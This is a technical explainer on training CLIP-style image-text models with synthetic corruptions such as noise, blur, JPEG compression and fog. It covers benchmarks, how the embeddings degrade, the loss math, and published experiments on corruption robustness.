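# Corruption augmentation in contrastive image-text pretraining

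## How CLIP-style models are trained, and how degraded images make them fail

CLIP-style models are image-recognition systems that learn from pictures and their captions instead of hand-assigned labels. Their training, called contrastive image-text pretraining, teaches them to give an image and its own caption similar vectors, and an image and another image's caption dissimilar ones. The family is named after OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, and includes OpenCLIP, SigLIP and Perception Encoder. A trained model can sort photographs into categories without having seen labelled examples of them, and engineers build it into systems for object detection, segmentation and image generation.

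CLIP-style models lose accuracy when an image is noisy, blurred, heavily compressed or obscured by weather. Researchers call such damage a common corruption, as opposed to an adversarial one, which someone has tuned to fool a particular model. Corruption augmentation tries to reduce this loss of accuracy by applying synthetic corruptions to training images at random, so that the model learns from noisy and blurred images too. It is hard to establish whether this works during pretraining, because much of the evidence comes from later fine-tuning or from ordinary supervised classifiers.

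### Two encoders and one loss

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained from scratch on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Its image encoder, either a convolutional network (ResNet) or a Vision Transformer (ViT), turns an image into a vector, and its text encoder does the same for a caption. Linear projections give the two vectors the same number of dimensions, and each vector is then rescaled to length 1 to produce the embedding of the image or text. Because all embeddings have length 1, the dot product of any two is their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1.

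Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. Write u_i for the embedding of image i and v_i for the embedding of its caption. The model computes all N × N similarities between the images and captions of the batch, of which N belong to true pairs and N² − N to false ones. The loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

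The left-hand term measures how well the model picks the correct caption for image i from the N captions in the batch. The right-hand term measures how well it picks the correct image for caption i. The loss is low when each image and its caption are far more similar to each other than to any other caption or image in the batch. These mismatched examples are called in-batch negatives, and they don't have to be collected separately because they come from the other pairs in the batch. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 incorrect ones.

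The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity counts. Suppose an image has similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with a wrong one. The right caption gets about four times the weight of the wrong one at τ = 0.07, CLIP's starting value, and about 22,000 times at τ = 0.01. Radford and colleagues let training adjust τ but capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100 because training became unstable above that.

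The formula has no term for image quality, so the model can learn to ignore noise or blur only from the images in its training batches. Radford and colleagues started from ConVIRT, a method developed for medical images, and reduced its image transformations to a random square crop from the resized picture. This was the only augmentation in CLIP's original training. They added no noise, blur or recompression, so the only damaged images CLIP trained on were those already in its web data.

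Radford and colleagues simplified the recipe because, with 400 million pairs, they did not worry much about overfitting. That reason is sensible but incomplete. Augmentation can also teach a model which changes to an image don't matter, and a large dataset does this only if it includes those changes often enough. When they fitted linear classifiers on the features of different models, a supervised network slightly beat CLIP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of very small images. They suspected this was partly due to the lack of scale augmentation, but did not test it.

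### Zero-shot classification

To classify an image, the user writes a short description of each candidate class, typically "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a truck", and passes the descriptions through the text encoder. The model then assigns the image to the class whose description has the embedding most similar to the image's. Accuracy measured this way is called zero-shot because the model is not trained on the task. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, which matches a ResNet-50 trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images.

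Using the template "a photo of a" instead of bare class names raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5. The text embeddings are fixed before any test image arrives, so a snowy or pixelated picture changes u but not any v. All the harm from corruption in this setting therefore comes through the image encoder. Adjusting the temperature doesn't help, because dividing every similarity by the same number doesn't change which class scores highest.

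### ImageNet-C and its error measure

The usual test for common corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built by applying 15 synthetic corruptions to the ImageNet validation images. They fall into four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
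- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Applying the same procedure to the CIFAR test sets gives CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. The corruption families overlap slightly because ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage.

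Fog is harder than a change of brightness, and a plain average of error rates would let the hard corruptions dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. With Ē_f(c) for model f's error rate under corruption c, averaged over the five severities, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_f(c)=\frac{\bar E_f(c)}{\bar E_{\text{AlexNet}}(c)}$$

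and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction and lower is better. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, a supervised classifier with only clean training images, scored 76.7. Its clean error was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. So it had improved on AlexNet much more on clean images than on damaged ones. A second measure, relative mCE, captures this by subtracting each network's clean error before dividing, and by that measure robustness had got slightly worse between AlexNet and the ResNets.

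Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to measure how models handle corruptions they haven't seen, so they discouraged training on its 15 corruptions and asked anyone who did to say so clearly. They allowed cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise, and supplied one extra corruption per family for further experiments. If a model is trained on Gaussian noise, a good score on Gaussian noise is much weaker evidence that it can handle new corruptions.

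Papers on CLIP often report plain accuracy at severity 5 instead of the mCE. The two figures can't be converted into each other, and accuracy at severity 5 is the harsher measure because the mCE also covers the four milder levels.

### Effective robustness

Any change that makes a model better in general will usually raise its accuracy on damaged images too. To separate the two effects, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness:

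$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the shifted accuracy expected of a model with that standard accuracy. β comes from a line fitted to the standard and shifted accuracies of 78 ImageNet classifiers with no special robustness training, after a logit transformation of both accuracies. A model on the line has ρ = 0.

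In their example, model A scores 80% on clean images and 75% on shifted ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is therefore one point more accurate on shifted images. Suppose the line predicts, from their clean accuracies, that A will score 68% on shifted images and B will score 80% (these two predictions are invented for illustration). Then A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −4. B does better on shifted images only because it is more accurate overall, and its score on them is lower than its clean accuracy predicts.

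An intervention can raise effective robustness, ρ, while lowering both standard and shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues found this in supervised classifiers trained adversarially. On a test of small changes between video frames, these networks had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but their accuracy on the shifted frames averaged 8.5 points below that of the same kind of network without adversarial training. They therefore wanted ρ reported with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the intervention brings, because a useful method should improve both.

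CLIP's reputation for robustness rests largely on this measure, applied to natural shifts. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift. All seven of their shifted test sets contained newly gathered images, such as sketches, video frames and objects in odd settings. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) applies the same formula to CLIP models and also tests only natural shifts. Neither result covers digitally corrupted images, and Taori and colleagues had already found that robustness to synthetic corruption transfers little or not at all to natural shifts. They also warned that β may follow a different trend on other shifts, so measuring effective robustness on ImageNet-C requires a line fitted on ImageNet-C.

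### How far accuracy falls

*BATCLIP* (Maharana, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to adapt CLIP at test time, but first reports the zero-shot accuracy of unmodified pretrained models on all 15 corruptions at all five severities. With a ViT-B/16 image encoder (a base-sized transformer that reads the image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels), accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1% on clean images to 37.92% under Gaussian noise at severity 5. Accuracy fell as severity rose for every encoder tested, and most corruptions caused a noticeable drop even at severity 1.

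The family columns below are simple averages of the severity-5 accuracies that Maharana and colleagues report for ViT-B/16, in per cent.

| Test set | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 90.1 | 44.7 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 66.6 | 22.1 | 38.4 | 49.2 | 30.0 | 35.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 67.7 | 11.9 | 21.4 | 38.1 | 23.5 | 24.5 |

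Noise lowers accuracy more than any other corruption family on all three. The weather column looks mild partly because it includes brightness changes. On ImageNet-C, the model's accuracy was 54.2% under altered brightness, compared with 29.9% under frost. Within the digital family, elastic distortion was nearly as damaging as noise, with accuracy of 12.7%. A larger encoder, ViT-L/14, did better on ImageNet-C, averaging 39.6% accuracy.

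CLIP's drop in performance depends on the image set as much as on the corruption, and CIFAR results need particular care because the images are only 32 pixels on a side. In *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression*, Chen, Namboodiri and Padget (2023) recompressed two test sets as JPEGs and scored CLIP by average precision. At quality 25, ViT-B/16 fell from 0.905 to 0.485 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.983 to 0.905 on STL-10, whose images are 96 pixels on a side. The same quality setting probably destroys more of what identifies an object when an image has few pixels to begin with. Chen and colleagues still called the weakness surprising, since web images vary in quality and CLIP might be expected to have learned to handle them.

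Maharana and colleagues tried prompt templates chosen to suit the degraded images, but the model's average accuracy at severity 5 did not change drastically. They tentatively suggested that this was because pretraining never optimised the image encoder for such damage.

### What happens to the embeddings

*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) examines how corruption affects image embeddings, using two quantities computed on labelled test images. Inter-class variance is the average squared distance between each class's mean embedding and the overall mean, so it is large when the classes are far apart. Intra-class variance is the average squared distance between each image's embedding and the mean embedding of its class. Ideally, inter-class variance is high and intra-class variance is low.

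Inter-class and intra-class variance both shrank as severity rose, for every type of corruption. Images of different things ended up with more similar embeddings, as did images of the same thing, which Bao and colleagues call embedding variance collapse. They then compared the variances with accuracy on CIFAR-100-C across 76 settings (15 corruptions at five severities, plus the clean images). Inter-class variance correlated with accuracy at 0.98, total variance at 0.94 and intra-class variance at 0.86.

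Their explanation uses a simplified model with two equally common classes. Each image has a hidden representation in four parts: a class signal μ (positive for one class, negative for the other), ordinary content such as background with d_irr dimensions, a shift s·δ that the corruption adds identically to every image, and random noise of strength s in d_noise dimensions. The number s is the severity. Rescaling the whole thing to length 1 gives the embedding, and with many images the inter-class variance approaches

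$$V_{\text{inter}}=\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+d_{\text{irr}}+s^2\|\delta\|^2+s^2 d_{\text{noise}}}$$

The class signal in the numerator stays constant while the denominator grows with severity. Because an embedding has a fixed length, the share that encodes the corruption cannot encode the class. With ‖μ‖² = 4, d_irr = 4, ‖δ‖² = 2 and d_noise = 1, inter-class and intra-class variance are both 0.5 on clean images. At s = 2, inter-class variance falls to 0.2 and intra-class variance to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 is in a component that all the images share, which is why their embeddings look alike. Intra-class variance falls only when the shared shift is large enough relative to the random noise. It did fall in the measurements, so Bao and colleagues conclude that common corruptions mostly add structured patterns that the image encoder carries into the embedding at the expense of class information.

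The correlation of 0.98 between accuracy and inter-class variance is limited evidence that lost variance causes the errors. Both fall as severity rises, and almost anything else that degrades with severity would also correlate with accuracy. Better evidence comes from raising the variance again and measuring accuracy. The paper's method, Mint, does this by adjusting a small set of normalisation parameters on unlabelled test images, using the model's own predictions as class labels. On CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, it raised average accuracy from 35.8% to 44.1%. Mint also adjusts the text embeddings, so some of the gain may come from that instead.

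BATCLIP offers a cleaner comparison because Maharana and colleagues tested each part of their method separately. Using only the part that pushes the class means of the image embeddings apart raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 61.2% to 73.2%, close to the full method's 73.9%. Using only the part that pulls image and text embeddings together left accuracy at 61.2%. The crowding of classes therefore seems to cause much of the error. But Mint's 44.1% is still more than 20 points below the 66.6% that the same kind of encoder reaches on clean CIFAR-100 images, so either crowding is not the only cause or test-time adjustment doesn't undo enough of it.

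Both groups attribute the problem to pretraining that did not prepare the image encoder for corrupted input. They only adapted pretrained models at test time, and neither group pretrained a model on corrupted images to see whether that would prevent the collapse.

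## Corrupting training images and keeping their captions

The simplest way to prepare an image encoder for damaged pictures is to damage some of its training images. The captions and the loss stay the same. A noisy photograph of a dog still has to match "a dog on a beach" better than any other caption in the batch, which pushes the encoder to recognize the dog despite the noise.

For each image in a batch, the training program does the following:

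1. With probability 1 − p, it leaves the image alone and goes to step 4.
2. Otherwise it draws a type of corruption and a severity at random.
3. It applies that corruption to the image.
4. It passes the image to the image encoder and the unchanged caption to the text encoder.

The method then computes the usual contrastive loss over the whole batch. With p = 0.5, 15 corruptions and five severities, a batch of 32,768 pairs would contain about 16,384 uncorrupted images and about 218 images for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity.

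This method requires choosing which corruptions to include and how severe to make them. If they include any of ImageNet-C's 15, the benchmark no longer tests only unseen corruptions. Severity needs an upper limit because the encoder can learn little about a caption from an image in which the object is hidden. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, omits severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. The lower limit is less clear. In the same benchmark, CLIP's accuracy dropped visibly under Gaussian noise only from severity 3, but Maharana and colleagues measured noticeable drops at severity 1 for most corruptions.

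### Formulas for noise, blur, JPEG and fog

In the formulas for noise, blur and fog, x is the original image, x′ is the corrupted one, and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

**Gaussian noise** adds an independent random number to every colour channel of every pixel:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}(x+\sigma\varepsilon,\;0,\;1),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

The clip function limits values to the valid range, and σ sets the severity. *RePercENT* (2026), a method that learns from the embeddings of a pretrained CLIP model, uses σ = 0.1. It saves time by computing the embeddings of its noisy images once, in advance. This isn't possible during pretraining because the encoder changes at every step.

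**Gaussian blur** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood:

$$x'(m,n)=\sum_{a,b}k_{ab}\,x(m-a,\,n-b),\qquad k_{ab}\propto e^{-(a^2+b^2)/2\sigma^2}$$

The weights k add up to 1. At σ = 1, a pixel directly next to the centre gets 61% of the centre's weight, and at σ = 2 it gets 88%, so a larger σ removes more fine detail.

**JPEG compression** works in several steps. The encoder separates brightness from colour and often halves the resolution of the colour channels. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses a discrete cosine transform to rewrite each block as 64 coefficients F, one for each pattern of stripes or checks, from coarse to fine. Then it rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size q:

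$$\hat F_{kl}=q_{kl}\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{F_{kl}}{q_{kl}}\right)$$

Decoding reverses the transform. Lower quality settings use larger steps. A coefficient of 14 becomes 10 with a step of 10, but 0 with a step of 40, which removes the coefficient's pattern from the block. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would be a problem inside a network but is harmless here because training never sends a gradient back through the corruption.

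**Fog** needs a random map F of its thickness, with values from 0 to 1. The diamond-square algorithm makes one by setting random values at the corners of a grid, filling in the midpoints with the average of their neighbours plus a random offset, and repeating at finer scales with smaller offsets. For an image whose brightest pixel is 1, the foggy version is

$$x'=\frac{x+\alpha F}{1+\alpha}$$

If the fog is equally thick at two pixels, the difference between their values shrinks by a factor of 1 + α. At α = 1.5, 40% of the original contrast remains.

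### Order of corruption, cropping and resizing

Web images come in many sizes, so the data loader crops and resizes each one to fit the encoder, often to 224 × 224 pixels. The same corruption can damage an image very differently depending on whether it is applied before or after this step.

Corruptions applied before resizing become weaker if the loader then shrinks the image, while those applied afterward keep their full strength. For example, a loader might shrink a photograph from 896 pixels on a side to 224 by averaging every 4 × 4 pixels into one. Averaging 16 independent noise values reduces noise with σ = 0.1 to σ = 0.025. A blur with σ = 2 pixels shrinks to half a pixel, and JPEG's 8 × 8 blocks shrink to 2 × 2. If the loader instead enlarges a small crop, it spreads each noisy pixel into a smooth blob, which looks different from pixel-by-pixel noise.

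ImageNet-C applies its corruptions to images that are already 224 pixels on a side, so corrupting training images after cropping and resizing them comes closest to the test. With real photographs, the camera usually adds noise and a website compresses the file before a program crops and resizes it. Corrupting first imitates this better and also varies the effective severity, because the source images differ in size. Mixing the two orders would be reasonable for a model that has to handle both.

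If JPEG compression comes last, its 8 × 8 blocks line up exactly with the 16 × 16 patches of a ViT-B/16. In ordinary web images, cropping and resizing have shifted and stretched the block pattern. An encoder trained only on the aligned pattern might perform worse on those images, though this is a guess from the geometry.

The loader also normalises pixel values by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation for each colour channel. CLIP's standard deviations are about 0.27, so noise added after normalisation with σ = 0.1 has a σ of only about 0.027 on the original scale. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) traces the weakness of CLIP's vision transformers under Gaussian noise to these constants, and reports that replacing them with the ones from the Inception networks made the models more robust. Comparisons of training with and without noise should therefore use the same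 constants in both runs, although this result doesn't come from training on noisy images.

### Varying the corruption within a batch

It would be easier to program one corruption for a whole batch and another for the next. This weakens the training signal. Suppose the corruption adds the same vector d to every image embedding, so that image j has the embedding a_j + d, and ignore the rescaling to length 1. The part of the loss that picks the right image for caption i then contains

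$$\frac{e^{(a_i+d)\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j+d)\cdot v_i/\tau}}=\frac{e^{a_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{a_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}$$

When every image in the batch has the same shift d, the half of the loss that picks the right image for a caption gives the encoder no reason to remove it, because the shift cancels out of the comparison. In a batch that mixes clean, noisy and foggy images, the shift no longer cancels, and a wrong image can score higher than the right one just because it has a different kind of damage. The half that picks the right caption for an image penalises even a shared shift, since d can be closer to some captions than to others. A batch with only one kind of corruption therefore still trains the encoder to remove the shift, but only through this second half of the loss.

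The corruption also has to be independent of the caption. If a program compressed only the images from a website that mostly sold shoes, the encoder could learn to associate compression with shoes.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, measured how much harm such links can do in already trained models. They classified each test image by the classes of its nearest neighbours in embedding space, and controlled how the images were processed. Accuracy fell when images of the wrong classes shared the test image's JPEG settings and images of the right class did not. CLIP-style models were the most sensitive of the groups tested. When the settings were assigned at random, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with identical processing.

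### Loss and gradient in a three-caption example

In an invented example, an image is in a batch with three captions, the first of which is its own, and the temperature τ is 0.01. The clean image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18 with the captions. After corruption these become 0.23, 0.21 and 0.20. The image still matches its own caption best, but the margin over the second caption falls from 0.10 to 0.02.

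Let s_j be the image's similarity to caption j, and let q_j be the share of the total weight that the model gives that caption. The half of the contrastive loss for matching the image to a caption is then ℓ = −log q₁, where caption 1 is the image's own.

For the clean image, the two wrong captions have weights of e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻¹² relative to the right one, which gives a loss of about 0.00005. For the degraded image, the relative weights are e⁻² and e⁻³, or 0.135 and 0.050, and the loss is log(1.185), about 0.17.

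Differentiating the loss gives the gradient for each similarity:

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s_1}=-\frac{1-q_1}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s_j}=\frac{q_j}{\tau}\quad(j=2,3)$$

| Image | Weight on right caption | Loss | Gradient for right caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | −0.005 |
| Degraded | 0.844 | 0.17 | −15.6 |

The degraded image's gradient is about 3,000 times larger. The gradient with respect to its embedding u is 100(−0.156v₁ + 0.114v₂ + 0.042v₃). Training moves the embedding in the opposite direction, towards the right caption v₁ and away from the wrong ones, most strongly from v₂, the closer of the two. The caption embeddings also receive gradients, so noisy images train the text encoder too.

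Corrupted images can therefore dominate what the encoder learns even when p is small. With p = 0.1, the model sees the degraded version one time in ten, but that version would still supply more than 99% of the average gradient in this example.

The example exaggerates the contrast, because real batches contain far more wrong captions. If all 32,767 wrong captions in a full batch had a similarity of 0.20 with the clean image, its loss would be about 0.9 instead of 0.00005. Most wrong captions are less similar than that, but the model can usually still learn something from a clean image. The contrast is also much smaller at a temperature of 0.07, CLIP's starting value, where the same two sets of similarities give gradients that differ by a factor of only two. Corrupted images may therefore have most influence later in training, once the temperature has fallen.

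A small share of corrupted images was also enough to improve accuracy on corrupted images in supervised training. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports results for convolutional networks trained with different shares of blurred images. On the test set with the strongest blur (σ = 2), networks trained without blurred images scored about 20%. Blurring 10 to 20% of the training images raised this above 80%, but larger shares of strong blur lowered accuracy on clean images. These networks were trained and tested on the same kind of blur, and their loss doesn't compare images with captions, so the figures are only a rough guide for CLIP-style models.

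### GLIDE's noised CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP models on very noisy images as early as 2021, for a different purpose. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, were building a system that generates pictures from text. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. CLIP can steer this process. At each step, the program calculates how to change the unfinished picture so that its embedding becomes more similar to the prompt's, and nudges the picture in that direction:

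$$\hat\mu=\mu+s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

Here μ and Σ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model predicts for the next, slightly less noisy image, f and g are the image and text encoders, c is the prompt, and s sets the strength of CLIP's guidance. Nichol and colleagues suspected that ordinary CLIP provided poor guidance because it had not been trained on noisy images like the intermediate x_t.

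They therefore trained "noised CLIP" models on images with the same range of noise that the diffusion model uses. If x₀ is the original image, its version at noise level t is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. The image fades as the noise grows, until almost nothing but noise is left. That goes far beyond severity 5 in ImageNet-C. The image encoder also receives t as an input, so it knows how noisy each image is. A CLIP-style model that classifies an ordinary damaged photograph has no such information.

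Otherwise the training objective was the same as CLIP's. The encoder read 64 × 64 pixel images in patches of 4 × 4 pixels. The main model, a ViT-L, trained for 390,000 steps with batches of about 32,000 pairs, half from CLIP's training data and half from the training data for DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier image generator. Nichol and colleagues then fine-tuned it for another 30,000 steps on a broader set of internet images.

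To find out whether the noise helped, they trained a smaller model on noised images from CLIP's dataset and compared it with a popular program that used ordinary CLIP for guidance. Their method produced images of equal or higher quality without the image augmentations and additional losses that the program needed. But the two methods guided different diffusion models, one at 64 pixels and the other at 256, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noisy training.

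In a separate human evaluation, CLIP guidance made pictures match their captions much better than no guidance did, but it did worse than a method that needs no CLIP model. GLIDE shows that contrastive training on heavily noised images is feasible at a large scale. None of these experiments measured zero-shot accuracy on noisy photographs, so they don't show whether such training makes a classifier more robust.

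### Stronger augmentation in general pretraining

Other researchers have added image augmentation to CLIP-style pretraining to improve overall accuracy. Fini, Astolfi and colleagues (2023), in *Improved baselines for vision-language pre-training*, suspected that the gains from many proposed changes to CLIP's loss came from better training recipes. Their recipe kept the contrastive loss and used augmentations from SimCLR, a method for learning from images without labels.

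Each training image yields one lightly cropped view and two strongly augmented ones. A strong view starts with a random crop that may cover as little as 8% of the image. The crop then undergoes random changes to contrast, brightness, saturation and hue (with probability 0.8), conversion to greyscale (0.2), Gaussian blur with σ between 0.1 and 2 (0.5) and a horizontal flip (0.5). The light view has its own projection layer and contrastive loss, so the model never has to learn from distorted images alone.

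They tested the recipe with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on YFCC15M, a set of 15 million image-caption pairs from Flickr. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was as follows:

| Image augmentation | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP crop | 32.7% |
| SimCLR-style augmentation | 35.2% |
| SimCLR-style augmentation with several views | 43.4% |
| BYOL-style augmentation with several views | 43.2% |

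Augmentation alone added 2.5 points. The jump to 43.4% probably has several causes, because that is also the score of the complete recipe. The recipe also includes label smoothing, which sets the target for the right caption slightly below 100%, so minimising the loss no longer requires near-certainty about a heavily distorted image. Label smoothing added 2.8 points in a separate ablation, and separate nonlinear projection layers for the strong views added about 2. BYOL's augmentations, which are stronger than SimCLR's, brought no further gain. Fini and colleagues attribute this to too much regularisation on top of already noisy captions.

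The complete recipe also improved ImageNet accuracy on other training sets, by 6.8 points with 3 million pairs and 9.1 with 29 million. Radford and colleagues had suspected that the lack of scale augmentation hurt CLIP on CIFAR-10. After 25 epochs on YFCC15M, the recipe raised zero-shot accuracy there from 72.9% to 83.5% with a large vision transformer, but only from 61.0% to 61.3% with a small one. All of these tests used clean images. Fini and colleagues didn't test blur separately from the other augmentations or evaluate on ImageNet-C, so their results don't show whether training with blur made the models less sensitive to it.

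Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, tested augmentation on a far larger scale. They started from an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 and changed its pretraining recipe one step at a time. They kept the same 2.3 billion image-caption pairs and a fixed budget of about 10²¹ operations, so a gain couldn't come from new data or more computing. They measured robustness as the average zero-shot accuracy over six test sets: ImageNet, ImageNet v2, ObjectNet, ImageNet Adversarial, ImageNet Rendition and ImageNet Sketch.

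The augmentation step added heavy random cropping, changes to brightness and saturation, and horizontal flips. It raised the robustness average, which covers six datasets, by 0.7 points. More than half of that gain came from ObjectNet, which contains everyday objects in unusual settings and improved by 2.4 points. The other five datasets improved by less than 0.4 points each on average. Most of the other changes to the recipe improved robustness more. For example, a final training stage at 336 pixels added 1.4 points, and a larger batch with twice as many training samples added 1.1.

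Bolya and colleagues think the brightness and saturation changes help with low light and documents, while heavy cropping encourages the model to use the whole caption. They added all three augmentations at once, on top of earlier changes, so the 0.7 points can't be divided between them. The result is also little evidence about common corruptions, because the recipe added no noise, blur or JPEG compression and the average doesn't include ImageNet-C. Of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, only brightness overlaps with the recipe, and it was already one of the mildest for CLIP. The next step in the recipe hid parts of some images and used a separate loss, rather than direct augmentation, to train the model to give them the same features as the full images.

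Their resolution schedule would also complicate corruption augmentation. Training starts with images 98 pixels on a side and ends at 336. A blur with a fixed σ in pixels would be more than three times as wide relative to the image at the start as at the end, so σ would have to grow with the resolution to keep the severity constant.

### Pretraining runs with noise or blur

No published CLIP-style pretraining run appears to add JPEG compression, fog or snow to its training images. Some runs do use noise or blur, usually as one augmentation among several. *UniCLIP* (2022), for example, includes Gaussian blur. *Contrastive Cross-Modal Knowledge Sharing Pre-training for Vision-Language Representation Learning and Retrieval* (2022) adds Gaussian noise to half its images, but in a part of the training that compares images with images. It adds the noise before resizing, so the strength of the noise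 at the encoder depends on the size of the original image.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tested blur in a controlled comparison, but only on parts of images. They wanted to stop CLIP from reading words in pictures instead of recognising objects. About 40% of their 1.1 billion training images contained text. They detected the text, resized the images to 224 × 224 and blurred the text with a radius of 15 pixels, enough to make it unreadable. They trained one ViT-B/16 on the blurred set and another on the originals, both from scratch for 340,000 steps.

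Blurring hardly changed zero-shot accuracy on clean ImageNet images, which was 68.34% with blurring and 68.66% without. On ImageNet images with the name of a wrong class written on them, blurring raised accuracy from 35.73% to 45.78%. A CLIP-style model can therefore train on many partly blurred images and lose little accuracy on clean ones. The objects mostly stayed sharp, so these results are weak evidence about blurring whole images. Removing all pairs with text in the image worked much better than blurring, with accuracy of 70.77% on clean images and 68.78% on those with misleading words.

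The most relevant pretraining experiment, by Ramos and colleagues, tested how much information about an image's processing can be recovered from its embedding. They recompressed each image with one of six JPEG settings, at quality levels from 75 to 95, where the differences are hard or impossible to see. They then used a linear classifier to identify the setting from the embedding. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, but the classifier exceeded 80% accuracy with some CLIP-style models. Accuracy was generally lowest for models trained on images alone, without captions or labels, and their training typically uses heavy augmentation.

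Ramos and colleagues tested whether augmentation was the reason by training a ViT-B/32 from scratch on YFCC15M twice, once with OpenCLIP's default recipe and once with added colour changes, greyscale and blur. Both runs lasted 32 epochs with the same hyperparameters. With the added augmentations, the embeddings revealed much less about JPEG settings and other processing, and the processing interfered much less with recognising objects. Fine-tuning an existing OpenCLIP model with the same augmentations also reduced the traces of processing in its embeddings.

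The encoder became less sensitive to JPEG compression even though the augmentations did not include it. This fits Bao and colleagues' explanation that corruption takes up space in the embedding at the expense of class information. But the compression was very mild compared with ImageNet-C, on which Ramos and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They also point out that SigLIP models retain less information about JPEG settings than some other CLIP-style models, although SigLIP training uses no heavy augmentation either. Something else in the data or the training must also affect how much of this information a model retains.

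## When the corrupted image no longer fits its caption

Keeping the original caption for a corrupted image only makes sense if the caption still describes the image. "A dog on a beach" fits a noisy photograph of the dog as well as a clean one. But if blur has wiped out the lettering in a photograph captioned "a shop with a closing-down sign in its window", nothing in the image shows what the sign is for. The contrastive loss still pushes both images towards their captions.

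### Lost information and unmentioned changes

These invented examples show how a corruption can change the fit between an image and a caption:

| Caption | Corruption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "a dog on a beach" | moderate noise | The caption still fits |
| "a red boat on a lake" | thick fog hides the boat | Nobody can check the caption against the image |
| "a sharp close-up of a bee" | blur | The caption is now false |
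| "a blurry photo of a dog", from another pair | blur on a clean photo of a dog | A caption that training counts as wrong now fits |

When noise is added to a photo of a dog, the caption doesn't describe the noise, so the encoder should learn to ignore it. Fog added over a boat destroys information, and if it removes every trace of the boat from the pixels, no encoder can detect the boat.

The loss still counts only the boat caption as correct. Suppose the batch also contains the caption "a lake in the morning", which fits the foggy picture equally well. The best the model can do is split the weight evenly between the two captions, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. At a temperature of 0.01, the gradient for the correct caption is then −50. In the earlier three-caption example, where the degraded image was still recognisable, it was −15.6. An image that has lost the content its caption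 describes can therefore produce a stronger gradient than one the encoder could still learn from.

Over many images of foggy lakes, some with boats and some without, these pulls partly cancel out. The remaining pull trains the encoder to represent what captions of such images usually mention. If most captions of foggy lakes mention boats, the encoder will learn to move the embeddings of foggy lakes towards those of captions that mention boats, whether or not the original image contained one.

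Limiting the severity helps, but no single limit suits every caption. A blur with σ = 2 pixels can remove small lettering from a 224-pixel image, while a dog that fills the frame stays recognisable. When Cao and colleagues blurred text, the model lost almost no accuracy on ImageNet, but ImageNet tests object recognition, so their result doesn't measure what the model lost on captions that quote a sign.

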